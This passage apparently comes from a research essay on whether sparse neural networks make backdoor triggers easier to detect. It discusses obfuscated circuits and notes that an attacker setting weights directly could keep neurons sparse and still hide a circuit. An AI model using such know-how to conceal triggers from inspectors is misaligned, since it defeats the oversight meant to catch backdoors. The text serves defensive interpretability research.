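A sparse network of a given size can therefore compute less than a dense one, so a developer must accept worse performance or pay for a larger network. The circuits of two-input gates built by Wang, Mao and colleagues are extremely sparse and recognised handwritten digits very accurately, but recognising digits is far easier than writing text or code.

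Even when each part of a system is easy to understand, it can be much harder to see what the parts do together. This is true of both Read's formula and the ReLU network built from a 3SAT formula.

Sparsity is more promising when training, rather than an attacker, sets the weights. A network that has learned a date or topic as its trigger needs some neurons to detect it, and these may be easier to spot when each has only a few connections. An attacker who sets the weights directly could keep each neuron to a few connections and still build an obfuscated circuit, since every circuit can be made from two-input gates.
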